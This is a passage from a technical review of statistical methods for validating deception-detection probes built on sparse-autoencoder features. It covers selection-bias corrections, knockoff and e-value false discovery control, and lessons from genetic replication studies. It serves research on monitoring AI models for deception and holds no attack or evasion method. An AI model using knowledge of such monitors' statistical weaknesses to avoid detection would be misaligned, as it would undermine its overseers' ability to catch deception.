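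In practice, the builder divides the range of z into narrow bins, counts the features in each, fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts, and calculates the curve's slope. With 32,768 features the curve is accurate in the middle, but the winner is at the far end, where there may be only a handful of features. If one real feature is alone at 0.90, the slope there depends almost entirely on the smoothing method. Forde and colleagues suggest that such methods need at least 30 independent real signals before a user can rely on them to do better than no correction, and a dictionary may not contain that many independent features for deception.

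A simpler approach is to assume that the true values are normally distributed, but this assumption can also fail. Andrews and colleagues simulated choosing neighbourhoods by their estimated effect on children's later incomes. Corrections based on a normal distribution reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

In a sparse dictionary, rare features have much smaller standard errors than common ones. Dividing each score by its standard error, which can be estimated by shuffling the labels, puts the scores on the same scale. But if rare features are also less informative, pooling them with common ones will shrink the common features' scores too much. Estimating the density separately for groups of features with similar frequency would avoid this, but each estimate would use fewer features.

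### Repeating the search on resampled data

The bootstrap treats the existing examples as if they were the whole population and watches how much the winner's score inflates when the search runs on samples from it. Sun and Bull proposed it for genetic scans in 2005. *Winner’s curse in rare variant analysis* describes the basic steps, which for a probe would be:

1. Draw as many examples as the data set contains, with replacement. About 37% of the original examples will be left out.
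2. Run the whole search on the drawn examples and record the winner's AUROC there.
3. Compute the same winner's AUROC on the examples left out.
4. Repeat at least 100 times and average the difference between the two AUROCs.
5. Subtract this average from the score that the search originally reported.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble repeated splitting, but the last step uses the splits only to estimate the bias and then corrects the score computed on the full data.

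The two AUROCs in each round are negatively correlated, because a draw that happens to include the examples a feature does well on leaves out the ones it does badly on. The difference between the two AUROCs therefore exaggerates the bias. Forde and colleagues describe a correction for this that Faye and colleagues later added.

Forde and colleagues propose a faster version that needs only the list of scores. It adds random noise to each feature's score and finds the new winner. It then estimates the bias as the winner's noisy score minus its original score. They smooth the estimates across ranks, so one round of added noise is enough.

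This version undercorrects when most features are useless. It treats the measured scores as true values, but measured scores are more spread out than true ones, so it underestimates how much of the winning score is due to noise. If all the features are useless and independent, the variance of the measured scores comes entirely from noise, and adding the same amount of noise again doubles it. The estimated bias is then 1/√2, or 71%, of the actual bias. With 32,768 useless features and 50 examples per class, the correction would lower the best score from 0.75 to 0.57 instead of 0.50. Sun and Bull's original method also left some upward bias when true effects were small.

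The bootstrap works only if every step of the search is code that can run again. It can't reproduce a researcher's decision to drop a layer after looking at a plot. It also puts several copies of some examples in each sample, so any cross-validation inside the search has to keep those copies in the same fold.

### Adding noise to the selection

In *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, Zrnic and Jordan (2022) change the search so that it needs less correction. The builder adds random noise to every candidate's score, picks the candidate with the highest noisy score, and reports its original score with a widened confidence interval. Data fission also adds noise, but it reports a second, noisier score for the winner instead of the original.

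The noise makes the choice depend less on the particular examples. Stability measures this dependence by comparing the search with a random guess, made with the best available probabilities by someone who knows the search method and the data distribution but hasn't seen the data. A search is η-stable if, apart from rare exceptions, no outcome is more than e^η times as likely as it is under that guess. An interval that would miss a fixed target with probability αe^(−η) then misses the selected target with probability at most α. When η = 0, the data don't influence the choice, and the ordinary interval is valid.

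This method adds too much noise to be suitable for a full dictionary. For 32,768 features, η = 1 and a 95% guarantee, the formula (with its other setting at one half) gives an interval of 2.6 standard errors on each side, compared with 4.8 for a Bonferroni correction. But the added noise averages about ten standard errors per feature, and the largest of 32,768 draws is around 100. Even with 1,000 examples per class, a perfect feature is only 39 standard errors above guessing, so the noise would determine which feature wins.

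On a shortlist of 20 finished probes, the noise still averages more than six standard errors, and the interval narrows only from 3.0 standard errors on each side to 2.6. That could be worthwhile if one probe is far ahead, but then there is little selection bias to correct. The method has an advantage over a data split when examples depend on one another in time, because it doesn't require two independent subsets. In a simulation with 50 observations and 50 to 200 features, it also picked better features than a data split that gave intervals of about the same width.

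### A lower bound for the selected probe

An operator may care less about the best estimate of a probe's AUROC than about a lower bound that the true AUROC almost certainly exceeds. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2023) provides such a bound for a model chosen from a shortlist by its score on an evaluation set. Every model must already have been trained on other data. The method needs only the true labels and each model's predictions on the evaluation set.

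It works in two stages. The first measures how much luck the winner gains from being chosen from a shortlist. The builder resamples the evaluation examples a few thousand times and computes every model's AUROC on each resample. The builder then converts each AUROC to a rank between 0 and 1 among that model's own resampled values and records the highest rank in each resample. The highest rank is only slightly inflated if the models make the same mistakes, because their ranks rise and fall together, but if they err independently, some model nearly always ranks near 1. The distribution of the highest rank determines how strict the second stage has to be.

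The second stage, bootstrap tilting, gives the evaluation examples unequal weights that lower the winner's weighted AUROC below the observed one. It adjusts the weights to lower this AUROC further until a score as high as the observed one would be improbable enough to satisfy the first stage. The winner's AUROC under the final weights is the lower bound.

Rink and Brannath ran 5,000 simulations per setting, with evaluation sets of 100 or 150 examples for AUROC. Their bounds held at least about as often as the stated rate, while the standard DeLong interval for AUROC failed too often. Testing several models on the evaluation set instead of one also produced a slightly better final model, mostly when data were scarce. On a breast-cancer data set with 175 evaluation samples, the selected model had an AUROC of 0.994 and a 95% lower bound of 0.983 or 0.984, depending on the shortlist. At least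 98% of the AUROC therefore survived correction for both selection and sampling noise.

Tilting fails if the winning feature classifies every example perfectly, because no reweighting can lower its score. It also fails for a whole dictionary. With 32,768 independent candidates, it would have to estimate probabilities near one in a million, and a few thousand resamples are too few for that.

### Correlated features, few positives and combined probes

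| Method | Correlated features | Very few positives | Probe that combines many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood | Unaffected | Normal threshold is wrong | Only if scored on data not used to fit it |
| *Inference on Winners* | Uses the correlations | Normal model is poor | Only if scored on data not used to fit it |
| Tweedie's formula | Distort the estimated density | Normal model is poor | Needs many comparable probes |
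| Bootstrap, resampling examples | Preserves them | Left-out score is very noisy | Reruns the fitting too |
| Bootstrap, scores only | Ignores them | Normal model is poor | Only if scored on data not used to fit it |
| Added noise | Valid, with no gain | Normal model is poor | Shortlists only |
| Bootstrap tilting | Preserves them | Bound is loose | Works on a shortlist |

Correlation between scores is the most serious problem for Tweedie's formula. When thousands of scores move together, their histogram can widen as it would if the features really differed. Groups of near-duplicate features can also create bumps in the tail, which the smooth curve fits as if they were real structure.

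With few positives, the normal approximation is inaccurate for extreme scores. Suppose a search has 10 deceptive answers and 1,000 honest ones. The null standard error of the AUROC is 0.092, so the normal approximation gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.94 for 32,768 features, while the exact distribution gives about 0.89. A builder who used the normal value would discard features that pass the correct test and would miscalculate the correction for the others. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't rely on the normal approximation, but each round would leave out only about four deceptive answers, so the AUROC computed on the left-out answers would be very unreliable.

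A probe that combines many features, such as a logistic regression on 100 selected features, needs a correction for fitting as well as selection, because fitting the weights to the same examples inflates its score further. Shrinking the 100 individual AUROCs does not help, because the AUROC of the combination depends on how the features overlap. The bootstrap can correct for both selection and fitting if every round repeats the ranking and the fitting. If the builder has kept some examples out of training and used them only to choose among finished probes, bootstrap tilting is the better choice, because it gives a guarantee for the probe the operator will deploy.

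None of the papers that introduced or reviewed these corrections tested them on language-model activations, and no published safety probe's score seems to have been corrected in any of these ways. Hu and Tang came closest, but they applied their shrinkage model to rewritten prompts. A trial on probes would require few resources. A researcher could run a dictionary search on half of a large labelled data set, correct the winner's score by each method, and compare each corrected score with the same feature's score on the other half.

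## Knockoffs and false discovery control for dictionary features

Shrinkage estimates the accuracy of one winning feature. A researcher who selects a whole list of features usually wants to know first how many were selected by luck. Methods that control the false discovery rate (FDR) address this question, and Enkhbayar has tried one of them, knockoffs, on an SAE dictionary.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

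A false discovery is a selected feature that has no real association with the label. The FDR is the expected value of

(number of false discoveries) / (number of selected features)

where the fraction counts as zero if the search selects nothing. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, give a plain reading. If a method controls the FDR at 10% and selects 100 features, one can expect at most about 10 of them to be false. A Bonferroni correction is much stricter, because it limits the chance of even one false discovery.

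The standard method, published by Benjamini and Hochberg in 1995, computes a p-value for each of m features and keeps the k features with the smallest p-values. Here k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and q is the target FDR. If 100 out of 32,768 features pass at a target of 10%, the cutoff is about 0.0003, which is 200 times the Bonferroni cutoff at the 5% level.

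The false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee requires p-values that are independent or, according to *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025), positively dependent in a particular sense. The p-values for dictionary features may meet neither condition. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) warns that correlation can also make the FDR a misleading average, because most searches may find nothing while the few that find something have a much higher proportion of false discoveries than the target rate.

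Testing features one at a time also selects redundant features. If deceptive answers tend to be apologetic, and apologetic answers tend to be long, a feature that responds to length will pass the test even if it adds no information about deception beyond what the apology feature provides.

### A synthetic rival for every feature

Candès and colleagues call a feature null if it adds no information about the label once the values of all the other features are known. Their method, model-X knockoffs, gives each feature a synthetic copy and compares the weights that a classifier assigns to the two, without using p-values.

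The copies must satisfy a swap condition. Exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. For example, swapping X₂ and X̃₂ in (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) must not change the distribution. Without the labels, nobody could then tell which member of a pair is the original. The builder must also make the knockoffs without looking at the labels.

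A shuffled copy of each feature would not work as a knockoff, because shuffling removes the feature's correlations with other features. A classifier can give weight to a useless feature because it correlates with a good one, so the useless feature would receive more weight than its shuffled copy too often.

If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero, variance one and correlation matrix Σ, there is an explicit recipe. For an example with feature values x, the builder draws the knockoff values from a normal distribution with

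mean x − SΣ⁻¹x and covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

where S is a diagonal matrix with entries s₁, …, sₘ. Each knockoff then has the same correlations with the other features as its original has, and feature j has a correlation of 1 − sⱼ with its own knockoff.

The builder next fits one classifier, such as an L1-penalised logistic regression, to all the features and knockoffs together, and computes for each feature

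Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

Swapping a feature with its knockoff flips the sign of its W. For a null feature, the swapped data are as probable as the original, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of the null features' W values behave like independent coin flips, regardless of the values' sizes.

The negative values therefore show roughly how many false discoveries to expect among the positive ones. For any threshold t, about as many null features should have W ≥ t as have W ≤ −t. The knockoff+ rule finds the smallest t for which

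(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every feature with W ≥ t. This keeps the FDR at or below q for any number of features and any relationship between features and label, provided that the examples are independent and the builder knows the distribution of the features.

Suppose 14 features have W values of 2.1, 1.9, 1.7, 1.6, 1.4, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2. Four of the possible thresholds give these ratios:

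| Threshold t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 2 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

At a target of 10%, the threshold is 0.7 and the rule selects ten features. If the eighth value were −0.9 instead of 0.9, the lowest ratio at any threshold would be 0.14, so the rule would select no features at a 10% target and seven at a 20% target.

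### Ten features or none

The 1 in the numerator sets a minimum number of selected features. Even with no negative values, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of selected features, so a target of 10% requires at least 10 features and a target of 5% requires at least 20. A single feature can pass only at a target of 100%, which doesn't limit false discoveries. Knockoff+ therefore can't be used to certify a monitor that reads one feature, however accurate that feature is.

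Suppose a dictionary has one perfect feature, which gets the largest W, and thousands of useless ones. For knockoff+ to select anything at a 10% target, the nine useless features with the next-largest absolute values of W would essentially all need to have positive W. That happens about once in 500 searches, and nine of the ten selected features would then be false.

Barber and Candès also describe a version without the added 1, which can select a single feature. But it controls only a modified false discovery rate, which divides the number of false selections by the total number of selections plus 1/q, where q is the target rate. At a target of 10%, a method that always selected exactly one feature, and always a false one, would have a modified rate of 1/11, or 9%, and would satisfy the guarantee.

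The false discovery guarantee limits the average share of false features in the whole list, so a builder also can't take the top feature from a list of ten and call it 90% certain to be real.

### What near-duplicates do to power

If two features in a dictionary are exact copies, neither adds information once the other is known. Both are therefore null by definition, and selecting either counts as a false discovery, even though it could make a good monitor. Candès and colleagues note that the same problem arises when one feature is an exact combination of others.

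Near-copies are distinguishable in principle, but they make the knockoffs too similar to the originals. The simplest recipe uses the same s for every feature,

s = min(2λ, 1)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Two features with a correlation of 0.99 force λ down to 0.01 or less, so s is at most 0.02. Every feature in the dictionary, including those unrelated to this pair, then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own knockoff. The classifier can hardly separate originals from copies, and even strong features get W values near zero.

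Giving each feature its own s reduces the problem, but finding the best values takes too much computation for a large dictionary. Candès and colleagues suggest dividing the features into blocks and solving a smaller problem for each, which works well if correlations between blocks are weak. Enkhbayar suggests testing groups of features first and then the features within each group.

### Knockoffs on Pythia-70M

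Enkhbayar used 4,096 film-review sentences and activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, knockoff+ selected 129 of the 512 features tested. Under the knockoff+ selection rule, at most 11 features can have had W values at least as far below zero as the selection threshold was above it. If the method's assumptions hold, about 12 of the 129 selected features are false discoveries.

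The assumption about the features' distribution is doubtful. SAE activations in this dictionary are never negative and are often exactly zero; the third-ranked feature was zero on 95% of the sentences. Enkhbayar made the knockoffs with the method for normally distributed features, so the copy of that feature is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. Anyone could tell the feature from its copy without the labels, which violates the swap condition.

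The knockoffs do roughly match the means and correlations of the originals, and Candès and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the method tolerates an estimated distribution. Shuffling the labels is an easy way to check whether it tolerates this mismatch. Every selection would then be false, so knockoff+ should select nothing in at least 90% of runs. Enkhbayar does not report such a check.

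Enkhbayar tested only the most active features because 4,096 sentences are too few to estimate the correlations among all 32,768. This filter ignored the labels, so it added no selection bias, but it excluded 98% of the dictionary. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important features. This is a serious drawback for safety probes, since a feature for deception may be rare in most text.

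Enkhbayar concludes that only about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment. This figure covers only the 512 most active features, and it is probably too low even for them, because an informative feature can miss the threshold. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. If null features are equally likely to have either sign, at most about 180 of the positive ones are null, so at least about 150 are informative. The selected list should contain about 117 of these.

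The paper also cites the large gap between the W values of selected and rejected features, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 1.79. Splitting any set of values at a threshold creates such a gap. For example, separating the top quarter of pure normal noise from the rest gives a d of 2.7.

The 77.4% accuracy was measured on the training sentences. Enkhbayar attributes it in one place to a classifier on the selected features and in another to a classifier on all 512 features plus their knockoffs. An unpenalised linear classifier would get about 72% of 4,096 training sentences right with 1,024 useless inputs, and 57% with 129 useless inputs chosen in advance. Enkhbayar's penalty would lower these baselines, but without a test on fresh sentences nobody can tell how much of the 77.4% is due to overfitting. Enkhbayar also used only one random seed, and another draw of the knockoffs could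 select different features.

### A list of real features is not an accurate probe

Even a perfect knockoff analysis would not measure how accurate a probe is. FDR control concerns whether the selected features have any association with the label, and a real association can be too weak to use. With 100,000 examples per class, the standard error of a useless feature's AUROC is 0.0013, so a feature with a true AUROC of 0.51 would be nearly eight standard errors above chance. A monitor built from such features could perform poorly even if none of them were false discoveries.

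Conversely, a probe built on 129 features, 12 of them useless, might work well, because the regression can give the useless ones small weights. An FDR of 10% therefore does not mean that 90% of the probe's margin above guessing will survive.

Knockoffs do not remove the winner's curse from the selected features' scores either, so the builder still needs fresh data or a correction for selection. In a three-way split, knockoffs can replace the ranking step.

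### Testing features by betting

E-values are another way to control the FDR, and they can certify a single feature's association with the label. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, no strategy makes money on average, so the chance of ending with $20 or more is at most 1 in 20.

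A builder could test a feature on fresh pairs of answers, one deceptive and one honest. For each pair, the builder multiplies the stake by 1.6 if the feature is higher on the deceptive answer and by 0.4 if it is lower. For a useless feature, both outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. For a feature with a true AUROC of 0.80, the stake typically grows by 21% per pair. The builder can stop at any point, or return later with more pairs, without invalidating the test.

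Wang and Ramdas propose a rule called e-BH. Given K features and a target FDR of α, it selects the k features with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(kα).

Each false discovery adds 1/k to the false share of the list. Its e-value is at least K/(kα), so 1/k is at most α/K times that e-value. There are at most K null features, and each has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. No step assumes independence, so the guarantee also holds when features are correlated.

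A single feature passes if its e-value reaches K/α, which is 327,680 for a dictionary of 32,768 features and a target of 10%. The feature with an AUROC of 0.80 would typically reach that threshold after about 66 pairs. But e-BH can miss many real features. According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), its actual FDR is often far below the target, so it could have selected more features.

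In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera applied e-BH to SAE features, but tested whether the model relies on a feature, not whether the feature predicts a label. Khera compared GPT-2 small with and without each feature (ablation) on a task where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, e-BH selected six of 89 candidates, and five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task.

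Knockoffs with a normal model selected none of the 89 on the same data. If Khera used knockoff+ with the same 5% target, the procedure could not have returned a list of six, because the shortest nonempty list it can return at that target has 20 entries.

Researchers can also use e-values to estimate the size of an effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for the average result of interventions on a model that remain valid however often a researcher checks them. With a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 tests to estimate an average of scores between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Asiaee's simplest method that allows repeated checking requires about 4,200. A version based on betting reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

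The same mathematics could give a lower bound for the AUROC of a frozen probe. Each score would record whether the probe ranked a fresh positive example above a fresh negative one.

### Features that predict and features that act

Ablation and association often give different answers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a 2026 study of acceptance tests in automated discovery, measured how often they differ, using SAEs trained on two layers of each of two small Pythia models. The study linked each feature to the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and kept the 150 features per layer with the strongest links. It then subtracted each feature's contribution on separate articles and measured whether the model became worse at predicting that token in particular.

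The effect appeared for 45% of the 405 features that could be compared with controls, and for 0.5% of control features with similar activity but links to other tokens. A strong association therefore made a causal role much more likely but did not establish one.

Some of the remaining 55% may have effects that the test missed. To check its sensitivity, the researchers ran it on directions built to influence the chosen token. In the smaller model, ablation detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the SAE features. In the larger model, the check often failed because removing the direction did not have the intended effect. The researchers also tried activating each feature where it was normally inactive. This supported 65% of the 405 features, while 30% passed neither test.

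Another 191 features dropped out because their token was too rare in the new articles. For 118 of them, the token was "send", from the name Townsend. It never occurred in the articles used for ablation, and all 140 of its occurrences in the selection data came from one article, so they provided less independent data than the count suggests.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that association scores cannot generally determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations only in certain directions. Two models could give identical outputs for all those activations, and so have the same correlations and probe weights, but produce different outputs after an edit in a new direction.

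In their simplest example, two coordinates always take the same value, and the model uses only the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect.

Guo and colleagues also compared the predicted and actual effects of ablating single features in four language models. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations, had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from linear probes. The probes scored below 50% partly because many features were inactive at the only token the probe used, which led to predictions of zero, and these counted as wrong.

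A monitor may not need a causal feature, because it reads activations without changing them. In the example with two identical coordinates, the unused one would be just as good a detector as the one the model uses. Requiring features to pass an ablation test could therefore exclude one that would make an accurate monitor.

Causal evidence matters more to an operator who wants to reduce deception by editing a feature. It may also help explain why a monitor works, but accuracy on fresh examples tests a monitor more directly. A monitor can stay reliable using a feature with no causal role, as long as that feature keeps occurring with deception, and it can miss some kinds of deception even if its feature has a causal role.

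## What replication failures in genetics teach about selected features

Geneticists have long searched very large numbers of variants, places in the genome where people's DNA differs, for a few real associations. They have also re-tested thousands of the variants they selected in new groups of people, while probe researchers have hardly begun comparable re-testing. Few early findings replicated consistently. Later ones held up much better, after researchers changed how they selected variants and how many people they studied.

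### Candidate genes

Before cheap genome-wide tests existed, researchers picked a few "candidate" genes that seemed relevant to a disease and compared them in patients and healthy people. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) found more than 600 reported associations between common variants and disease. Of the 166 studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. According to *Genetics in psychiatry*, "consistently" meant a positive result in at least 75% of follow-up studies.

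Some of the other 160 associations were real. Well over half were found again at least once, and a later analysis of 301 studies covering 25 associations found support for eight. But the real effects were small. The risk versions of two genes linked to schizophrenia raised the odds of the disease by an estimated 12% and 7%.

Depression genes did worse when researchers re-tested the 18 most-studied ones in 2019, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They ran up to 640 tests on 16 well-known variants, covering eight measures of depression and interactions with experiences such as childhood trauma. One result passed their significance threshold of about 0.003, and chance alone would produce about two. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes. The samples were large enough to detect effects of the size that earlier studies had reported, even if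 half the diagnoses had been assigned at random.

The earlier studies were far too small. In one large genome-wide study, the variant with the strongest evidence changed the odds of depression by only 4.4% per copy. A study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the 5% significance level. Among 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and environment published from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345, yet 65% reported positive results. In a study of 345 people, half of them patients, a common variant would reach significance only if it appeared to raise the odds by at least 35%. If the real effect was 4.4%, about one in five significant results would show the effect in the wrong direction.

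Selective publication made this worse. In the same group of studies, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones. If journals mostly publish positive first results, readers mostly see the successful results of a search spread over many laboratories.

### A threshold of 5 in 100 million

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests hundreds of thousands or millions of variants without choosing genes in advance. Researchers usually call a variant significant only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) traces this number to an early proposal that assumed 100,000 genes with five variants each. Testing both versions of every variant makes a million tests, and a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level gives 0.05/1,000,000.

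Those assumptions are out of date, so Dudbridge and Gusnanto estimated the threshold by shuffling. They took 2,989 British people from control groups, labelled half of them "patients" at random, tested about 359,000 variants and recorded the smallest p-value. Over 10,000 repetitions, the variants behaved like about 228,000 independent tests. Extrapolating to a complete set of variants gave about 693,000 tests and a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, close to the original figure. They also tried a shortcut that calculates the effective number of tests from the correlations between variants, which gave only 33,000. A probe builder using such a shortcut for a dictionary could set the p-value threshold several times too high and let through too many false positives, so shuffling labels is safer.

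The strict threshold works because real associations are so rare. For a class of tests,

odds that a significant result is real = prior odds × power / threshold

where power is the chance that a real effect passes. The Wellcome Trust Case-Control Consortium, which ran a large early GWAS, assumed ten real genes among a million independent regions and a power of 50%. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the odds are then 10,000 to 1 against a significant result being real. With 5 × 10⁻⁸, they are 100 to 1 in favour. Candidate-gene researchers thought their prior odds were much better than this because they had biological reasons for choosing their genes, but those reasons turned out to be poor guides.

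A stricter threshold requires a larger sample. Detecting the 4.4% depression effect with 80% probability takes about 170,000 people at a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, five times as many as at 0.05. In *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021) relaxed the threshold tenfold in simulations. Of the discoveries this added, 18% were false with about 20,000 people and 8% with more than 120,000.

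Independent replication is a further safeguard. The textbook chapter *Genome-Wide Association Studies* recommends testing the selected variants on new people from the same population before trying other populations. It adds that the new sample should ideally be larger than the first, because the original effect is probably an overestimate and a small re-test could miss a real effect. The re-test covers only the variants that passed the first test, so its threshold can be much less strict than 5 × 10⁻⁸.

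Significant variants from genome-wide association studies usually replicate when the new sample is large enough. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* reports 155 successes in 181 attempts among Europeans. Of the 168 attempts with enough information to calculate power, 147 succeeded, compared with 149 expected. Most of the original studies had already included a replication stage, which helps explain the high rate.

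Lower replication rates do not necessarily mean that the findings were false. *Beyond volume*, a 2025 study of brain shape, kept a fifth of its data for replication and confirmed 76 of 148 associations. *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets* reports that only 40% of reported associations reach genome-wide significance again. Genome-wide significance is a much harder test than replication at 0.05, and many real effects will fail it.

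### Does the winner's curse explain the failures?

If selection bias is the main reason that effects shrink, correcting for it should predict how many will replicate. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, tested this on published genetic studies of traits such as height. Of the 332 papers they collected that had attempted replication, 100 had enough usable data, covering 1,652 independent loci (regions of the genome). They corrected each reported effect by conditional likelihood, calculated its chance of reaching significance at the 0.05 level in the replication sample, and summed these chances to predict the number of replications.

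| Loci | Predicted without correction | Predicted with correction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,652 | 1,498 | 888 | 793 |
| 707 with similar ancestry and accurate sample sizes | not given | 458 | 457 |

For the full set, the correction accounts for 87% of the gap between the uncorrected prediction and the result. The rest of the gap comes entirely from the 945 loci outside the second row, where 430 replications were expected and 336 occurred. Some of the papers reporting these loci tried to replicate their findings in people of a different ancestry. Others gave one maximum sample size for all variants, although data were missing for some, which made the replication look more powerful than it was. When Palmer and Pe'er used maximum sample sizes in the calculation for the 707 loci, the prediction no longer closely matched the result.

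The correction also helped predict which of the 707 loci would replicate. Ranking them by their corrected chance of replication gave an AUROC of 0.785, compared with 0.582 without correction. The near-perfect total is somewhat less impressive because it comes from 39 of the 332 papers, and papers that report their data carefully may differ in other ways. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, argue that the winner's curse is often not enough to explain failed replications, and their model also includes differences between studies.

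The bias varies greatly between variants. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* describes 100 random divisions of data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. In the divisions where a variant for body mass index passed the threshold, its estimated effect was up to five times its average over all divisions. For variants whose smallest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or lower, the excess was under 25%. In a psoriasis example from *The projack*, all ten leading variants had smaller effects in a replication with 10,000 people, though the strongest variant's effect shrank comparatively little.

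### Which correction works best

Correct totals do not guarantee good estimates for individual variants. Forde and colleagues examined this by splitting UK Biobank data into two halves of about 166,000 people each. They selected variants in one half at a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, corrected the effects, and used the other half as a stand-in for the truth. Then they swapped the halves.

The table gives the average squared error, multiplied by 1,000, for two of their three traits. The empirical Bayes column uses a version of Tweedie's formula that forces the estimated density to fall steadily towards the tails. The bootstrap is the fast version that needs only the list of scores. The last method adjusts every p-value for the false discovery rate and converts the adjusted value back into an effect size.

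| Selection data | No correction | Conditional likelihood | Empirical Bayes | Bootstrap | FDR-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI, first half | 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| BMI, second half | 1.48 | 1.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Height, first half | 1.42 | 4.57 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Height, second half | 2.06 | 4.08 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.49 |

Conditional likelihood did worse than no correction in all four rows. A variant that averages over possible true effects did better, but was still worse than no correction in three. The bootstrap reduced the error by about 40% on average. Forde and colleagues found much the same order of methods in simulations of a million variants under eight combinations of sample size, heritability and number of real effects.

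This seems to conflict with the success of conditional likelihood in Palmer and Pe'er's study, likely because they predicted totals, where errors for individual loci partly cancel. Sample size is another likely reason. In the simulations, conditional likelihood removed the average bias well with 30,000 people and many weak effects, but with 300,000 people there was little bias to remove and it overcorrected. The method may therefore be adequate for predicting how many of 200 selected features will pass a re-test, but it is a poor choice for correcting the score of one feature near the threshold.

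### Two-stage studies and joint analysis

When testing every variant on every person was expensive, researchers often tested all the variants on some of the people in a first stage, then only the most promising variants on the rest in a second. Under strict replication, a variant had to be significant in the second-stage data alone. Skol and colleagues (2006), in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis*, showed that combining the data from both stages almost always detects more real effects, even though the combined test needs a stricter threshold. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that joint analysis uses the strength of the first-stage evidence, while strict replication uses only the fact that the variant passed the first stage.

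Suppose a study tests a million independent variants in two stages, each with half the people, and variants with a first-stage p-value below 0.01 go forward. A real variant has a true effect of 6 standard errors in the full sample, or 4.2 in each half. About 10,000 variants go forward by chance, so strict replication requires 4.6 standard errors in the second stage. The real variant passes both stages 36% of the time. Joint analysis requires 5.5 standard errors in the combined data, and the real variant passes 70% of the time.

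Joint analysis is less suitable for measuring an effect because, as Palmer and Pe'er warn, the combined estimate includes the biased first stage. In this example, the combined estimate is about 8% too high on average when the variant passes. The second-stage estimate is unbiased if researchers report it for every variant they follow up, but it is 24% too high if they report only the variants that pass strict replication, because passing is another round of selection.

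A probe builder could use joint analysis to choose features from two batches of labelled prompts. The builder would then need a third batch to measure the probe's accuracy, and would have to report that score whether or not it was good.

### From variants to features

| Genetics | Safety probes |
|---|---|
| Variant | Dictionary feature |
| Correlated variants in one region | Near-duplicate features |
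| Population structure | Prompt templates that differ between classes |
| Ancestry | Domain |
| Polygenic score | Linear probe on many features |

Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so they are correlated, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. One real effect can therefore make hundreds of neighbouring variants significant, most of them only because they are correlated with the variant that has the effect. For this reason, geneticists count loci (regions of the genome) instead of variants. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, for example, kept the variant with the smallest p-value and grouped with it all significant variants within a million DNA letters whose squared correlation with it was above 0.1. They repeated this with the remaining variants until none were left.

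Counting variants separately can be very misleading. In one half of the UK Biobank data, Forde and colleagues found 31 significant variants for type 2 diabetes, and 29 of them had larger effects in the other half. The 31 variants represented only two independent signals, so this was weaker evidence against the winner's curse than it looked. Near-duplicate features pose the same problem, since thirty features that all respond to apologies will pass or fail a re-test together. A builder can group features by how their activations correlate, but features in a dictionary have no equivalent of chromosome position to limit which pairs need checking.

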